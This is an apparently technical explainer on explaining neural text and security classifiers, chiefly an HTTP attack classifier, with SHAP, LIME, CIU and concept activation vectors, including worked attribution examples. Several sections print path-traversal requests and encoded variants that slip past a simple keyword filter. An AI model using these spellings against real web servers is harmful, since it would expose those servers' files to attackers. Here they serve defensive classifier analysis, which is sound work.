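# Concept-Based Explanation of Text and Security Classifiers with Feature Attributions and Concept Activation Vectors

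## Attributions, concepts and the classifiers they are meant to explain

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort comments into abusive and harmless ones, or requests to a web server into ordinary traffic and various kinds of attack. Most modern text classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store what they learn in millions of numbers that nobody can read as a rule. Researchers have therefore developed methods that try to work out what a trained network's outputs depend on. Feature attribution, the most popular of these, scores how much each feature of an input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) contributed to one prediction. Concept-based explanation measures whether the network's output responds to a property that a person can name, such as "path traversal" in a web request or "negative emotion" in a comment.

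Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is an attribution method that uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction inside a network that stands for a concept, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and tried it on image classifiers. Rejimol Robinson, Prasad and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Validating network attack concepts*. They built concepts of network attacks from features picked out by SHAP and a second explanation method, then tested those concepts with CAVs.

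### How a classifier arrives at a score

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers), transforms it and passes the result on. The vector a layer produces for a given input is its activation. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function can turn the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

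*Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models* (Marmello, 2025), a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino, examines a classifier of HTTP requests, the messages that browsers and other programs send to web servers. The classifier is built on RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. It has twelve layers and sorts requests into 21 classes, nearly all of them types of attack, such as Dir-Traversal, Injection and Code-execution.

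A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a piece of punctuation or white space. In a RoBERTa model of this size, every layer represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. The layers mix information between tokens, so the vector for "passwd" in an upper layer depends partly on the surrounding tokens. The tokenizer also puts a special token in front of the text, and the activation of this token is the [CLS] vector. The final classification step uses only the [CLS] vector, so training pushes the network to gather the information needed to classify the whole text in that vector.

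Concept tests compare the activations of different texts, so they require a choice between using all the token vectors and using only the [CLS] vector. In one layer, a 40-token request has 30,720 numbers and a 400-token request has 307,200, but the [CLS] vector has 768 numbers in both cases.

The gradient measures how strongly a logit depends on each number in an activation. Suppose the gradient of the Dir-Traversal logit is 0.5 at one of the 768 positions of the [CLS] vector. Raising the number at that position by 0.01 then raises the logit by about 0.005. The whole gradient is the list of all 768 such rates. These rates hold only for small changes around the given input, so they can poorly predict the effect of deleting an entire word. For images, researchers often take the gradient with respect to each pixel. Kim and colleagues take it with respect to a layer's activation, which carries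 over more easily to text because a word such as "passwd", unlike a pixel value, can't be increased by a small amount.

### Network records and free-form requests

Many security classifiers work on tables. An intrusion-detection system may summarise each network connection as a row, with columns such as protocol, duration, number of bytes and failed logins. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023), a survey of explanation methods in security, gives the example of a port scan, in which an attacker tries a machine's connection points one after another. An analyst would trust the classifier's verdict if the explanation was based on many connections, short durations and a low rate of successful logins, each of which is a column or nearly one. Because a column means the same thing in every row, an analyst can average the attribution for duration over ten thousand rows and can describe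 a port scan as a combination of a few columns.

An HTTP request offers no such columns. Take this one:

`GET /view?file=../../etc/passwd`

GET is the method for retrieving something from the server. The part up to the question mark names a page of the web application, and the rest sets a parameter called "file". Its value would normally be the name of a document, but here it contains "../" twice, and each "../" means "go up one folder". If the application keeps its documents in /srv/pages, two steps up lead to the root of the disk, and the rest of the path leads to /etc/passwd, the file in which Unix systems list their user accounts.

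Security engineers call this path traversal. According to MITRE's *CAPEC-126*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, the attacker manipulates a path to exploit weak input checking and reach data that well-formed requests should not be able to retrieve. The entry's example also shows why an attack's wording is a bad way to define it. The application deletes every dot-dot-slash sequence before it uses the path, so the attacker writes each dot as "%2e", its standard URL encoding. Applied to the request above, this gives "file=%2e%2e/%2e%2e/etc/passwd". To an engineer the two requests are the same attack, although the tokens that express the traversal are different. Conversely, a clumsily written but harmless page may request "../images/logo.png", which contains the dot-dot-slash sequence but is not an attack.

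Length also varies. Marmello's samples begin with an IP address, followed by the request line and then headers for the host, the browser, the accepted languages and more. Any of these headers can be longer, shorter or absent, and the suspicious string may appear near the beginning of one request and at the end of another.

### Four kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why the classifier labelled this request Dir-Traversal. A global explanation concerns the classifier's behaviour over many inputs, such as all requests in the Dir-Traversal class. Either kind can be a list of features or a statement about a concept. The table illustrates the four combinations with invented findings about the example request.

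| | One request | The whole class Dir-Traversal |
|---|---|---|
| Features | "../" and "passwd" added most to the score | "../" has the highest average attribution |
| Concept | The score rises when the activation moves towards "path traversal" | The score rises in this way for 90% of the requests |

SHAP belongs in the upper left cell, and averaging its results is an attempt to produce the kind of explanation in the upper right. The TCAV ("testing with CAVs") score belongs in the lower right. It is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step in the direction of the concept raises the logit.

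Kim and colleagues argue that local explanations do not simply add up to a global one. In their example, two pictures of cats each have an attribution map, and the ears are brighter in one map than in the other. The maps don't show how much ears matter for the class "cat", so a person who wants to know has to go through the pictures one by one. Two local explanations within a class may even contradict each other. A class-wide figure, however, may not hold for a particular input. If the score rises for 90% of requests, the alert an analyst is examining may be among the 10% for which it doesn't.

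The gap between features and concepts is harder to close. Kim and colleagues describe the network's state as belonging to one vector space, whose axes are input features and individual neurons, and human understanding as belonging to another, whose axes are concepts. An interpretation is a function from the first space to the second, and a CAV is a simple, linear way to build one. In the example, two quite different classifiers could produce the same list of features for the original request, with a high attribution for "../". One matches the literal characters and would miss the version with "%2e", while the other responds to an attempt to leave the permitted folder, however the attacker spells it.

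A concept test addresses this question directly, but in practice a CAV exists only for a concept that somebody thought of and illustrated with examples. Kim and colleagues concede that no interpretation will cover every concept a person might have. Attribution doesn't require choosing concepts in advance, so it can reveal a feature that nobody expected. The main argument for combining the two methods is that researchers can use attributions to decide which concepts are worth testing with CAVs.

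*Concept activation vectors* (2025), an analysis of the method and of ways to attack it, notes that a linear classifier's accuracy in telling concept examples from other inputs indicates how far the network has encoded the concept, while the TCAV score is meant to quantify how much the concept contributes to the prediction of a class. A network can score high on the first measure and low on the second, because it may carry information that its classification step ignores. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of concept explanations, report the same criticism of probing, a related technique that trains a separate classifier on activations. The probe may detect a mere correlation that the network never uses.

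### Who wants which explanation

An analyst triaging alerts decides about one request at a time, so a local explanation suits the task. A short list of tokens may be enough if it agrees with what the analyst knows about the attack, but often it does not. When Bhusal and colleagues asked security experts to judge existing methods, the experts rated the methods' usability as poor and wanted explanations that fit their own knowledge more closely. This gives some support to explaining classifiers through concepts, since experts already use them, but the study evaluated attribution methods and did not test concept-based ones.

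A developer is more interested in the class as a whole, and above all in shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in real use. Marmello's HTTP classifier was a good place to look for shortcuts because its accuracy was high on the training data and low in testing. It labelled one request in the thesis Dir-Traversal, but the true label was Remote-file-Inclusion, an attack that makes a server load a file from elsewhere. LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model around a single input, attributed much of this prediction to the word "filename". When Marmello removed the word, the prediction changed to Other. For another request, the prediction of Code-execution depended almost entirely on "php", which shows little more than that a PHP script is involved.

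The training data are confidential, so we can only guess where the "filename" pattern came from. It may come from requests like MITRE's own example attack, in which the parameter is called "filename". A classifier that saw many such requests could perform well by learning the parameter's name, and an attacker could then evade it by targeting an application that uses a different parameter name.

An auditor checks a classifier before or during its use and needs findings that others can repeat. In a dissertation organised around a loop of auditing, measuring and improving, Gniewkowski built a language-model classifier for HTTP traffic, then used explanation methods to audit it systematically and found weaknesses. Class-wide concept scores seem attractive for audits because the auditor can choose the concepts without retraining the model. Access may be the obstacle, since a CAV requires the classifier's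 internal activations and gradients, which a vendor may not share, while SHAP can work from the outputs alone.

### The procedure in five steps

The combined method runs as follows, with the example request as a guide.

1. Compute attributions. SHAP or a similar method scores the tokens of each request, and averages over many requests give a ranking for the class. "../" and "passwd" might come out near the top, and so might "file".
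2. Group the important features into concepts. A person decides which features belong together and names what they have in common. "../", "etc" and "passwd" suggest path traversal. The word "file" may be part of the same idea, or it may be a shortcut that deserves a test of its own.
3. Collect examples. The test needs a set of inputs that have the property and a set of counterexamples, usually random inputs. Kim and colleagues experimented with as few as 30 images for a concept, and Marmello used about 50 short texts for path traversal. If every example contains a literal "../", the resulting direction may stand for those characters and not for the attack.
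4. Test with a CAV. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, the CAV points across the boundary towards the concept examples, and the gradient shows whether a step that way raises the logit of the class.
5. Check the result by another route. Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images produces a CAV, so a single score proves little. The analyst can repeat the test against random concepts, or delete the tokens in question and see whether the prediction changes.

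The grouping and the choice of examples depend on human judgement, and an error in either affects the score. The first step is also less reliable than it looks. Bhusal and colleagues found that attribution methods disagree widely about which features matter, so two analysts who start from different methods may test different concepts.

Rejimol Robinson and colleagues applied their version to a dataset of network connections and reported consistent results. Marmello doubts that the approach transfers to language models, because their inputs vary too much. Marmello makes this point only in passing, and the thesis does not test the combination directly, because it runs attribution and concept tests side by side with concepts chosen by hand. The worry is still reasonable, because an important feature in a table is a column that appears in every row, while in a request it is a string that the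 next attacker may write differently or put somewhere else.

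## Computing feature attributions and summing them up for a class

The game-theory rule behind SHAP comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the classifier's output for a class is the payoff they share. Imagine that the features enter the input one at a time, in random order. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in the output at the moment it enters, taken over every possible order. As a formula:

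`φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]`

Here n is the number of features and i is the feature being scored. The sum runs over every subset S of the other features, including the empty one. v(S) is the classifier's output when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding i to S (its marginal contribution). The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of the n! possible feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to order the features before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order those after it.

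Many other rules could divide the output, but Lundberg and Lee argue for the Shapley rule from three requirements, which Marmello restates. The values must add up to the difference between the output and a starting value. A feature that is absent from the input must get zero. If the classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every subset, its value must not fall. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley rule meets all three requirements, none of which concerns whether a person can understand the result.

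### Removing a column and removing a token

A neural network can't run on an input with missing features, so computing v(S) requires a convention for replacing absent features. For tabular data, SHAP replaces them with values from a background set of other rows. To remove "duration" from a connection, it can run the classifier on that connection with the actual durations of 100 other connections, one at a time, and average the outputs.

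Nothing comparable exists for tokens, because the twelfth token of one request has no particular relation to the twelfth token of another. Software therefore deletes the token or replaces it with a neutral placeholder. RoBERTa's pretraining uses such a placeholder to train the model to predict hidden tokens, but the labelled requests later used to train the classifier normally contain none. Deleting a token and replacing it can produce different outputs, in which case the same token in the same request gets a different SHAP value under each method.

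### A worked example

This example reduces the earlier request for ../../etc/passwd to three features: "GET", "../" and "etc/passwd". The table gives invented Dir-Traversal outputs for two classifiers. "GET" never changes either classifier's output, so the table has no separate rows for it.

| Suspicious tokens present | Output of classifier A | Output of classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
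| "../" only | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "etc/passwd" only | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For classifier A, "../" enters before "etc/passwd" in half of all orders and raises the output from 0.1 to 0.4, a contribution of 0.3. In the other half, it enters later and raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, a contribution of 0.4. Its SHAP value is the average, 0.35. Likewise, "etc/passwd" contributes 0.4 when it enters first and 0.5 when it enters later, so its value is 0.45. The value of "GET" is 0. The three values sum to 0.8, the difference between the starting output of 0.1 and the final output of 0.9.

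Alone, the two suspicious tokens add 0.3 and 0.4. Together they add 0.8, so 0.1 comes from their combination. The Shapley rule splits this 0.1 equally between the tokens, so the final list of attributions doesn't show it separately.

Averaging can hide much larger joint effects in the same way. Classifier B hardly reacts to either token alone. "../" contributes 0 if it is added first and 0.7 if it is added second, while "etc/passwd" contributes 0.1 or 0.8. The averages are again 0.35 and 0.45, so an analyst would get the same list for both classifiers. Yet a harmless forum post that mentions "etc/passwd" but not "../" would score 0.5 with A and only 0.2 with B. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to build a concept from the list, because path traversal combines a way out of the folder with a target file.

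### Reducing the number of evaluations

Computing exact values requires the classifier's output for every subset of features, and n features have 2^n subsets. Three features need eight evaluations, but a 32-token request needs about 4.3 billion, and each additional token doubles the number. At a thousand evaluations per second, a 40-token request would take about 35 years.

Kernel SHAP runs the classifier on a sample of feature subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. The model's coefficients estimate the SHAP values. A subset of k of the n features gets the weight (n − 1) / (C(n,k) × k × (n − k)), where C(n,k) is the number of subsets of that size. For 40 tokens, a subset with one token has a weight of 0.025, while a subset with 20 tokens has a weight of less than one trillionth. The nearly empty and nearly full subsets get the largest weights because they isolate the effect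 of one token.

Sampling makes the calculation possible but not always quick. In *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2024) needed a little over ten minutes to explain 1,000 records from Kitsune, a detector that learns normal traffic patterns and flags departures from them. For another detector, HELAD, analyzing 200,000 packets required 335 GiB of memory, and they abandoned SHAP for HELAD after a smaller run was also too slow.

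SHAP's software selected a different method for Marmello's text classifiers, the Partition explainer. It arranges the tokens in a tree, joining neighbours into pairs, pairs into longer chunks, and so on up to the whole text. It considers only orders in which each chunk enters as a block, so when a token enters, the neighbouring chunk at each level of the tree is either wholly present or wholly absent. A balanced tree over 32 tokens has five levels, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations of present and absent chunks for each token, or 32² = 1,024 in all. This explains the n² in SHAP's documentation page *Exact explainer*, which gives the growth in computation as 2^n for Shapley values and n² for the tree-based values.

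The documentation calls the results Owen values, which extend Shapley's rule to players who belong to groups. A contributor on GitHub argues that the correct name is Winter values when groups are nested inside other groups. The results generally differ from the Shapley values of the formula above, and the difference depends on the tree.

The tree also affects the explanation an analyst reads. When the explainer runs out of evaluations, it often assigns credit to a whole chunk of the input, which SHAP's *Partition explainer* describes as sensible for text. A single score for "../../etc/passwd" would be more useful than separate scores for its pieces, but a poorly placed cut could join the end of the path to the protocol version that follows it. *ShapBPT* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem in images by building the tree from the image itself, and reports better explanations in fewer steps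 than SHAP's inflexible hierarchy gives. A tree that follows URL syntax seems a natural counterpart, though the experiments covered only images.

Even n² becomes too large for long inputs. *FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) explained malware classifiers that read programs as long sequences of low-level instructions. One Android sample had 28,245 instructions, and the square of that is almost 800 million. The Partition explainer ran out of memory on both malware classifiers until *FINER* used whole functions instead of single instructions as the features.

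### LIME and CIU

LIME also deletes parts of the input and fits a linear model to the outputs, but it weights the samples differently. Samples closer to the original input get more weight, given by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original (cosine distance for text) and σ sets how fast the weight falls. LIME minimises the weighted squared error and limits the model to a fixed number of words so that a person can read it.

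For classifier A, if all four rows of the table count equally, the best linear fit has coefficients of 0.35 and 0.45, the same as SHAP. However, it predicts 0.875 for the full request rather than 0.9, because LIME doesn't require the parts to add up to the classifier's output. If rows close to the full request count for more, the coefficients move towards 0.4 and 0.5, the amounts by which the output falls when "../" or "etc/passwd" is deleted from the full request. LIME therefore tends to measure what would change this prediction, while SHAP averages a token's effect over all the contexts in which it might appear.

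LIME's samples are random, so two runs can differ. Marmello also found that LIME worked on words and gave one score to a word that occurred twice, while SHAP scored each occurrence and included punctuation. This matters for web attacks because "../" is all punctuation, so a word-based explanation can miss the clearest sign of a path traversal.

Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU), which Kary Främling developed in the 1990s, fits no model at all. It holds the other features at their actual values, varies one feature over its possible values, and records the lowest and highest outputs, min and max. It then computes two numbers:

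`CI = (max − min) / (highest possible output − lowest possible output)`

`CU = (actual output − min) / (max − min)`

Contextual importance (CI) measures how much a feature could matter for this input. Contextual utility (CU) measures how favourable its current value is for the class. Suppose the output for "attack" ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 as the number of failed logins varies, and the actual number gives 0.65. On an output scale from 0 to 1, the importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the utility is (0.65 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.75. Failed logins therefore matter a good deal here, and the current count fairly strongly favours "attack". SHAP merges importance and utility into one number.

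Much of this advantage disappears with tokens, which are either present or absent. For classifier A, "../" has an importance of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and "etc/passwd" has 0.5. Both have a utility of 1, and any token that matters can only have a utility of 0 or 1. Varying one feature at a time also misses cues that can substitute for each other. If either token alone were enough to produce 0.9, deleting one would change nothing and CIU would give both an importance of 0, whereas SHAP would give each 0.4. CIU can avoid this by varying several features together, which gives the pair a joint importance of 0.8, but someone must first decide to group the two tokens.

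### From single predictions to a class

An analyst can describe a whole class by computing attributions for many of its inputs and averaging them for each feature. The mean keeps the direction of the effect, but opposite effects cancel out. If "php" raises the Code-execution output by 0.3 in half the requests and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, its mean attribution is 0. The mean absolute attribution is 0.3, which reflects the size of the word's effect but not its direction. Kumar and Thing ranked the columns of their network records by mean absolute SHAP value.

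With text, the analyst must also decide whether to average a token's values over all requests or only those that contain it. Suppose that 80 of 100 traversal requests contain "../", with an average value of 0.30, and that one request contains "thumbnail", with a value of 0.60. "thumbnail" ranks higher if the average covers only the requests that contain the token (0.60 against 0.30), but "../" ranks higher if it covers all 100 (0.24 against 0.006). Tables don't have this problem because every column has a value in every row.

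Averaging attributions over occurrences favours rare words. A collection of requests may contain thousands of strings that occur only once, so the average for each is a single measurement. Some of these measurements will be very high because of the rest of the request, and those strings fill the top of the ranking. In Marmello's LIME averages for source code, "double" ranked second for Java although it occurred only once in the samples.

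One remedy is a frequency cut-off that leaves out any token occurring in fewer than, say, five requests. Marmello doubts that this would help, since rare words often strongly influenced the predictions in which they occurred. Their influence is a good reason to keep them in an explanation of a single request, but a class summary should describe what the classifier usually depends on. A more serious drawback of a cut-off is that it treats each spelling as a separate feature. Ten encodings of the same traversal might each fall below the limit, even though together they account for a large part of the class. An analyst could spot both problems if the summary had no cut-off and printed the number of requests beside each average.

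### How attributions can mislead

Most subsets of a request's tokens are not well-formed requests. For example, deleting the question mark, half of the path and the word "Host" leaves a string unlike anything in the training data. The classifier still returns an output, and v(S) still counts toward the average. A token can therefore get a high score because removing it breaks the request, regardless of its connection to the attack. For a similar reason, He et al. replaced suspicious parts of programs with parts of benign ones. In the example request, the equivalent would be to replace "../../etc/passwd" with "report.pdf", which keeps the request well-formed.

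The choice of baseline also determines what the attributions explain. If a request scores 0.9 and the baseline is ordinary traffic with an average output of 0.1, the attributions divide the difference of 0.8 among the features and explain why the request doesn't look ordinary. If the baseline is other attacks with an average output of 0.8, only 0.1 is left to divide, and the attributions explain why the request scores slightly higher than those attacks. Both baselines are legitimate, but analysts who use different ones can't compare their attributions.

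Features that occur together cause two problems. If nearly every traversal in the training data contains both "../" and "etc/passwd", an input with only one of them is atypical, and the output for it is a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour on real traffic. Kernel SHAP assumes that features are independent. According to *general usage*, the introduction to an R package, an extension for dependent features approximates the true Shapley values more accurately. The second problem is that interchangeable tokens share credit. Two tokens that would each be sufficient alone get 0.4 each in the example above, and three would get 0.27. If an attacker can express an idea in many ways, each token may therefore get a low attribution even when the classifier depends heavily on the idea.

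The tokenizer also causes a problem by splitting words into fragments. One of the highest-ranked "words" in Marmello's SHAP results is "jection", presumably the end of "injection". Adding up the scores of a word's fragments gives a usable figure, but generally not the one SHAP would have produced if the word had been a single feature. LIME's word splitting has the opposite problem, leaving separate elements joined. One of its top entries, "27whoami", combines the remains of an encoded quotation mark (%27) with the command "whoami".

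### Faithful to the classifier, useful to the analyst

An attribution is faithful if the features it ranks highly are the ones the classifier's output depends on. Evaluations in security sometimes confuse this with whether an analyst can use the attribution. Bhusal and colleagues explained a detector of anomalies in system logs with several methods. Three of them gave the most weight to the first event in a suspicious sequence, a notice that a block of data was arriving. An expert with more than ten years of experience said this event should not have ranked highly. The explanations may have been wrong, or they may have been faithful to a detector that relied on an irrelevant event. An expert's opinion can't settle which, and the study consulted only one expert for this application.

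Deleting the top-ranked features is a more direct check. He et al. replaced the highest-scoring parts of a malicious program with benign material and measured how far the malware probability fell. They did the same for a classifier that detects vulnerabilities in source code. The table shows the average fall for SHAP and two gradient-based methods. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the input, and DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with a reference value.

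| Classifier and parts replaced | SHAP | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware, 25 functions | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.118 |
| Windows malware, 25 functions | 0.063 | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Vulnerable code, 10 tokens | 0.486 | 0.395 | 0.550 |

On each of the three classifiers, a gradient-based method beat SHAP, though it was not always the same method. Bhusal and colleagues likewise found that gradient-based methods identified relevant features better than LIME and SHAP did. SHAP needs only the classifier's outputs, but this is little advantage in the combined procedure because the concept test needs the network's internals anyway. It would make sense to run at least one gradient-based method alongside SHAP. The drops for the two malware classifiers are small in absolute terms, and replacing the 25 supposedly most important functions usually did not change the verdict.

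He and colleagues responded by changing the classifier as well as the explanation. Their system, FINER, creates altered training samples, such as malicious programs with their highest-scoring parts replaced by benign code, and trains the classifier to label these as harmless. It also combines several attribution methods, giving more weight to those that do better on the deletion test for each program. After retraining, SHAP's figure rose by 3% for vulnerable code, 7% for Android malware and 46% for Windows malware, with no loss of overall accuracy. Some improvement was expected because the training rewards the classifier for much the same behaviour that the test measures. Retraining also produces a different classifier, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain one already in use.

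Labels from security experts, who marked the malicious functions in 13 files from three malware samples, give more independent support. In 11 of the 13 files, FINER's scores separated those functions from the rest better than those of an existing tool, DeepReflect. In one file that steals login data, FINER ranked the two functions that decrypt and copy the data highest. An analyst can start work from this ranking but would get little help from a few highlighted instructions scattered among 28,245.

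Kumar and Thing tested faithfulness by comparing SHAP with TRUSTEE, a tool that trains a decision tree to imitate a detector. For three subsets of Kitsune's records, SHAP's top features included 40%, 60% and 10% of the features on the matching branch of the tree. They report an average score of 0.167, although these three figures average 0.37. They conclude that the two methods conflict for two of the three detectors they could compare. But agreement with the tree is only informative if the tree imitates the detector well, and agreement was highest for HorusEye, where the tree's predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. The spread across Kitsune's subsets is more useful, since it suggests that a class summary can change considerably depending on which records go into it.

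Their results for a third detector, ENIDrift, show that even tabular attributions can be unreadable. ENIDrift converts packets into vectors of 200 numbers, and SHAP ranked components 115, 89 and 47 highest. No analyst can tell what those components stand for, so they can't be grouped into a named concept.

He et al. also compared two ways of moving from small features to larger units. The first scores individual instructions and selects the functions that contain most of the important ones. The second scores each function as a whole. With gradient-based methods, the first approach gave less faithful explanations, with deletion scores lower by an average of 55% for Android malware and 31% for Windows malware. On average, fewer than half of the selected functions were the same. Building a concept from a list of top-ranked tokens follows the first approach. For HTTP requests, it may be better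 to compute attributions for whole parameter values, paths and headers.

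## Turning important features into named concepts with example sets

The first step of the combined procedure gives an analyst a ranking of strings for a class. For Dir-Traversal, the top strings might be "../", "passwd", "%2e%2e/", "etc", "file", "win.ini" and "..\\". A concept test needs examples and counterexamples of a concept rather than a ranked list, and choosing them takes several judgements that the attributions don't settle.

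### Grouping the features

Rejimol Robinson and colleagues merged features selected by SHAP and CIU, and report that various combinations can represent an attack. There is therefore more than one way to group the features in a ranking.

An engineer can group important features by meaning. "../", "%2e%2e/" and "..\\" belong together because each moves up one folder. "etc", "passwd" and "win.ini" (a Windows settings file) point to a target, and "file" is a parameter name. This works only for strings the engineer recognises, so unfamiliar strings may be left out, even though finding unexpected features is a main reason to compute attributions.

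Grouping by co-occurrence needs no such knowledge. It compares how often two strings appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

`lift(a, b) = N × N(a and b) / (N(a) × N(b))`

N is the number of requests, and N(a) is the number that contain string a. Suppose 600 of 1,000 traversal requests contain "../", 500 contain "passwd" and 450 contain both. The lift is 1.5, so the strings appear together more often than they would by chance. If 150 requests contain "%2e%2e/" and only 9 of these also contain "../", the lift for those two strings is 0.1, because an attacker usually uses only one spelling. Grouping strings by co-occurrence therefore keeps the parts of a typical attack together but separates different spellings of the same part.

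Embeddings, which are vectors that represent strings, have roughly the opposite tendency. Strings that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors, so alternative spellings should lie close together, but so do many opposites, such as "love" and "hate". A sensible order is to use embeddings to propose alternative spellings, let a person remove the false matches, and then look for co-occurrence between the merged groups.

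The analyst next writes the group as a rule that a request either meets or fails. Writing the rule reveals choices that are hard to see in a list of strings. The rule "moves up a folder or names a system file" would include a harmless forum post about /etc/passwd. Changing "or" to "and" would exclude a traversal that steals the application's own source code. "Leaves the permitted folder" is closest to what engineers mean by path traversal. An analyst who uses the name "path traversal" for a rule that only looks for a literal "../" will later read too much into a positive test.

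*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) lists three properties a concept should have. Its examples should be meaningful on their own, they should resemble one another and differ from examples of other concepts, and the concept should be necessary for predicting the class correctly. A domain expert can judge the first two properties by reading the examples, but the third depends on the classifier.

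The expert should sort and name the examples without seeing the proposed name. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw identical feature-based explanations confidently found support for contradictory conclusions, and a suggested name could lead the expert to make the same error. The analyst could mix 20 requests that meet the rule with 20 that narrowly fail it, then ask the expert to sort them and name the groups. If the expert's sorting of a request doesn't match the rule, that suggests the rule is faulty or the request is a borderline case.

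### One idea in many spellings

For tabular data, the rule can be a condition on columns. "More than 100 connections in two seconds, with fewer than 5% successful" describes one kind of port scan, and a single query finds every matching row. For text, the obvious substitute is a list of keywords. The next table shows how the keyword "../" performs on variants of the example request and on two harmless requests.

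| Part of the request | What it is | Attack? | Contains "../"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `file=../../etc/passwd` | The original | Yes | Yes |
| `file=%2e%2e/%2e%2e/etc/passwd` | Encoded dots | Yes | No |
| `file=..%2f..%2fetc%2fpasswd` | Encoded slashes | Yes | No |
| `file=..\..\windows\win.ini` | Backslashes, for a Windows server | Yes | No |
| `file=..%5c..%5cwindows%5cwin.ini` | Encoded backslashes | Yes | No |
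| `/pages/../images/logo.png` | A clumsy image link | No | Yes |
| `comment=type+cd+../+to+go+up` | A reply in a forum | No | Yes |

The keyword matches one attack in five and both harmless requests. Adding more keywords has limited benefit because a single step up the directory tree can be written in many ways. Each dot can appear as ".", "%2e" or "%2E", and the separator can be a slash or a backslash, each with three spellings, which gives 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 combinations. Some applications decode their input twice, so "%252e" also works because it becomes "%2e" and then a dot. A longer list also flags more harmless text.

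A better rule decodes a copy of the request until nothing changes, turns backslashes into slashes, and reads the path from left to right, adding one for each folder entered and subtracting one for each step up. If the count ever falls below zero, the path has climbed above its starting point. The original attack gives −1 and then −2, while the image link gives 1, 0 and 1. The rule flags all five attacks and neither harmless request. However, it misses "file=/etc/passwd", which reaches the target without climbing, and flags a harmless "file=../images/logo.png". An expert has to decide such cases. The classifier must still receive the original text, since the aim is to learn how it handles the different spellings.

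People have to read and label the examples for a concept such as "negative emotion", because ordinary language has no equivalent of decoding. "What a lovely way to lose a weekend" expresses annoyance without an openly hostile word, and "I can't complain" expresses contentment with a negation and a verb of complaint.

### Choosing examples and counterexamples

Kim and colleagues point out that a user can specify a concept after the model is trained, just by supplying examples. These examples define the concept for the test, whatever name the analyst gives it.

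Whole requests resemble the training data, but they also contain unrelated features. If 40 of 50 traversal examples come from the same scanning tool, they may share its browser header, and the resulting direction may partly represent the tool. Fragments such as "../../etc/passwd" avoid this, but a classifier trained on full requests has never seen a bare path. Lee and colleagues describe a technique by Na and colleagues, who cut sentences into meaningful phrases and repeated each phrase until it filled a sentence of fixed length. This makes phrases of different lengths comparable, though the repeated text is unnatural. For HTTP, an analyst could instead insert differently spelled traversals into ordinary requests from many sites and browsers.

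Counterexamples matter as much as the concept examples, because the direction reflects whatever separates the two sets. They are usually random inputs, but *relative* TCAV uses examples of another specific concept instead (*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, 2021). The table shows how the choice of counterexamples changes what a test of path traversal measures.

| Counterexamples | Main difference from the traversal examples |
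|---|---|
| Random requests, mostly ordinary | Being an attack of any kind, as well as the traversal |
| Requests with other attacks | What distinguishes traversal from those attacks |
| The same requests with "report.pdf" as the file | The path |
| Requests with "../" that stay inside the site | Leaving the permitted folders |

Matched counterexamples, which resemble the concept examples in everything but the property of interest, give the most specific result. They also take more work, and the result holds only for the contrast between those two sets. For example, a direction that separates traversal from code injection may not separate traversal from ordinary traffic.

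Guidance on how many examples a concept needs comes mainly from work on images. Ghorbani and colleagues consider 10 to 20 examples per concept enough for TCAV. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) introduced a faster way to compute CAVs in *FastCAV*, using 60 concept images against 60 random ones and averaging over 30 fresh draws of the random set. A text concept that can be written in many ways probably needs more examples, but variety matters more than the total. Thirty requests that cover encoded dots, encoded slashes and backslashes define path traversal better than fifty with a literal "../". The analyst should also leave some examples of each form out of the CAV calculation and use them for later checks.

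Counting how often the concept occurs in the data before running any test helps show whether the classifier could have learned it. If 1,700 of 2,000 Dir-Traversal requests meet the rule, compared with 25 of 50,000 ordinary ones, the classifier had plenty of examples to learn from. If only three training requests meet it, a high score needs another explanation.

Such a count can also explain a surprising result. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for an image classifier's "basketball" class was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Of the 50 training images they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. Jerseys therefore predict the class well in that dataset, but they don't help the classifier recognize a ball photographed on a shelf.

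### The circularity objection

Suppose SHAP ranks "../" and "passwd" highest because they raise the Dir-Traversal score. The analyst collects requests full of these strings, finds the direction that leads towards them, and tests whether a step in that direction raises the Dir-Traversal score. It very likely will, because the strings were chosen for raising that score. In the extreme case, the concept examples are requests that the classifier already labels Dir-Traversal. The direction then nearly represents the class itself, and the concept will score high whatever it is named.

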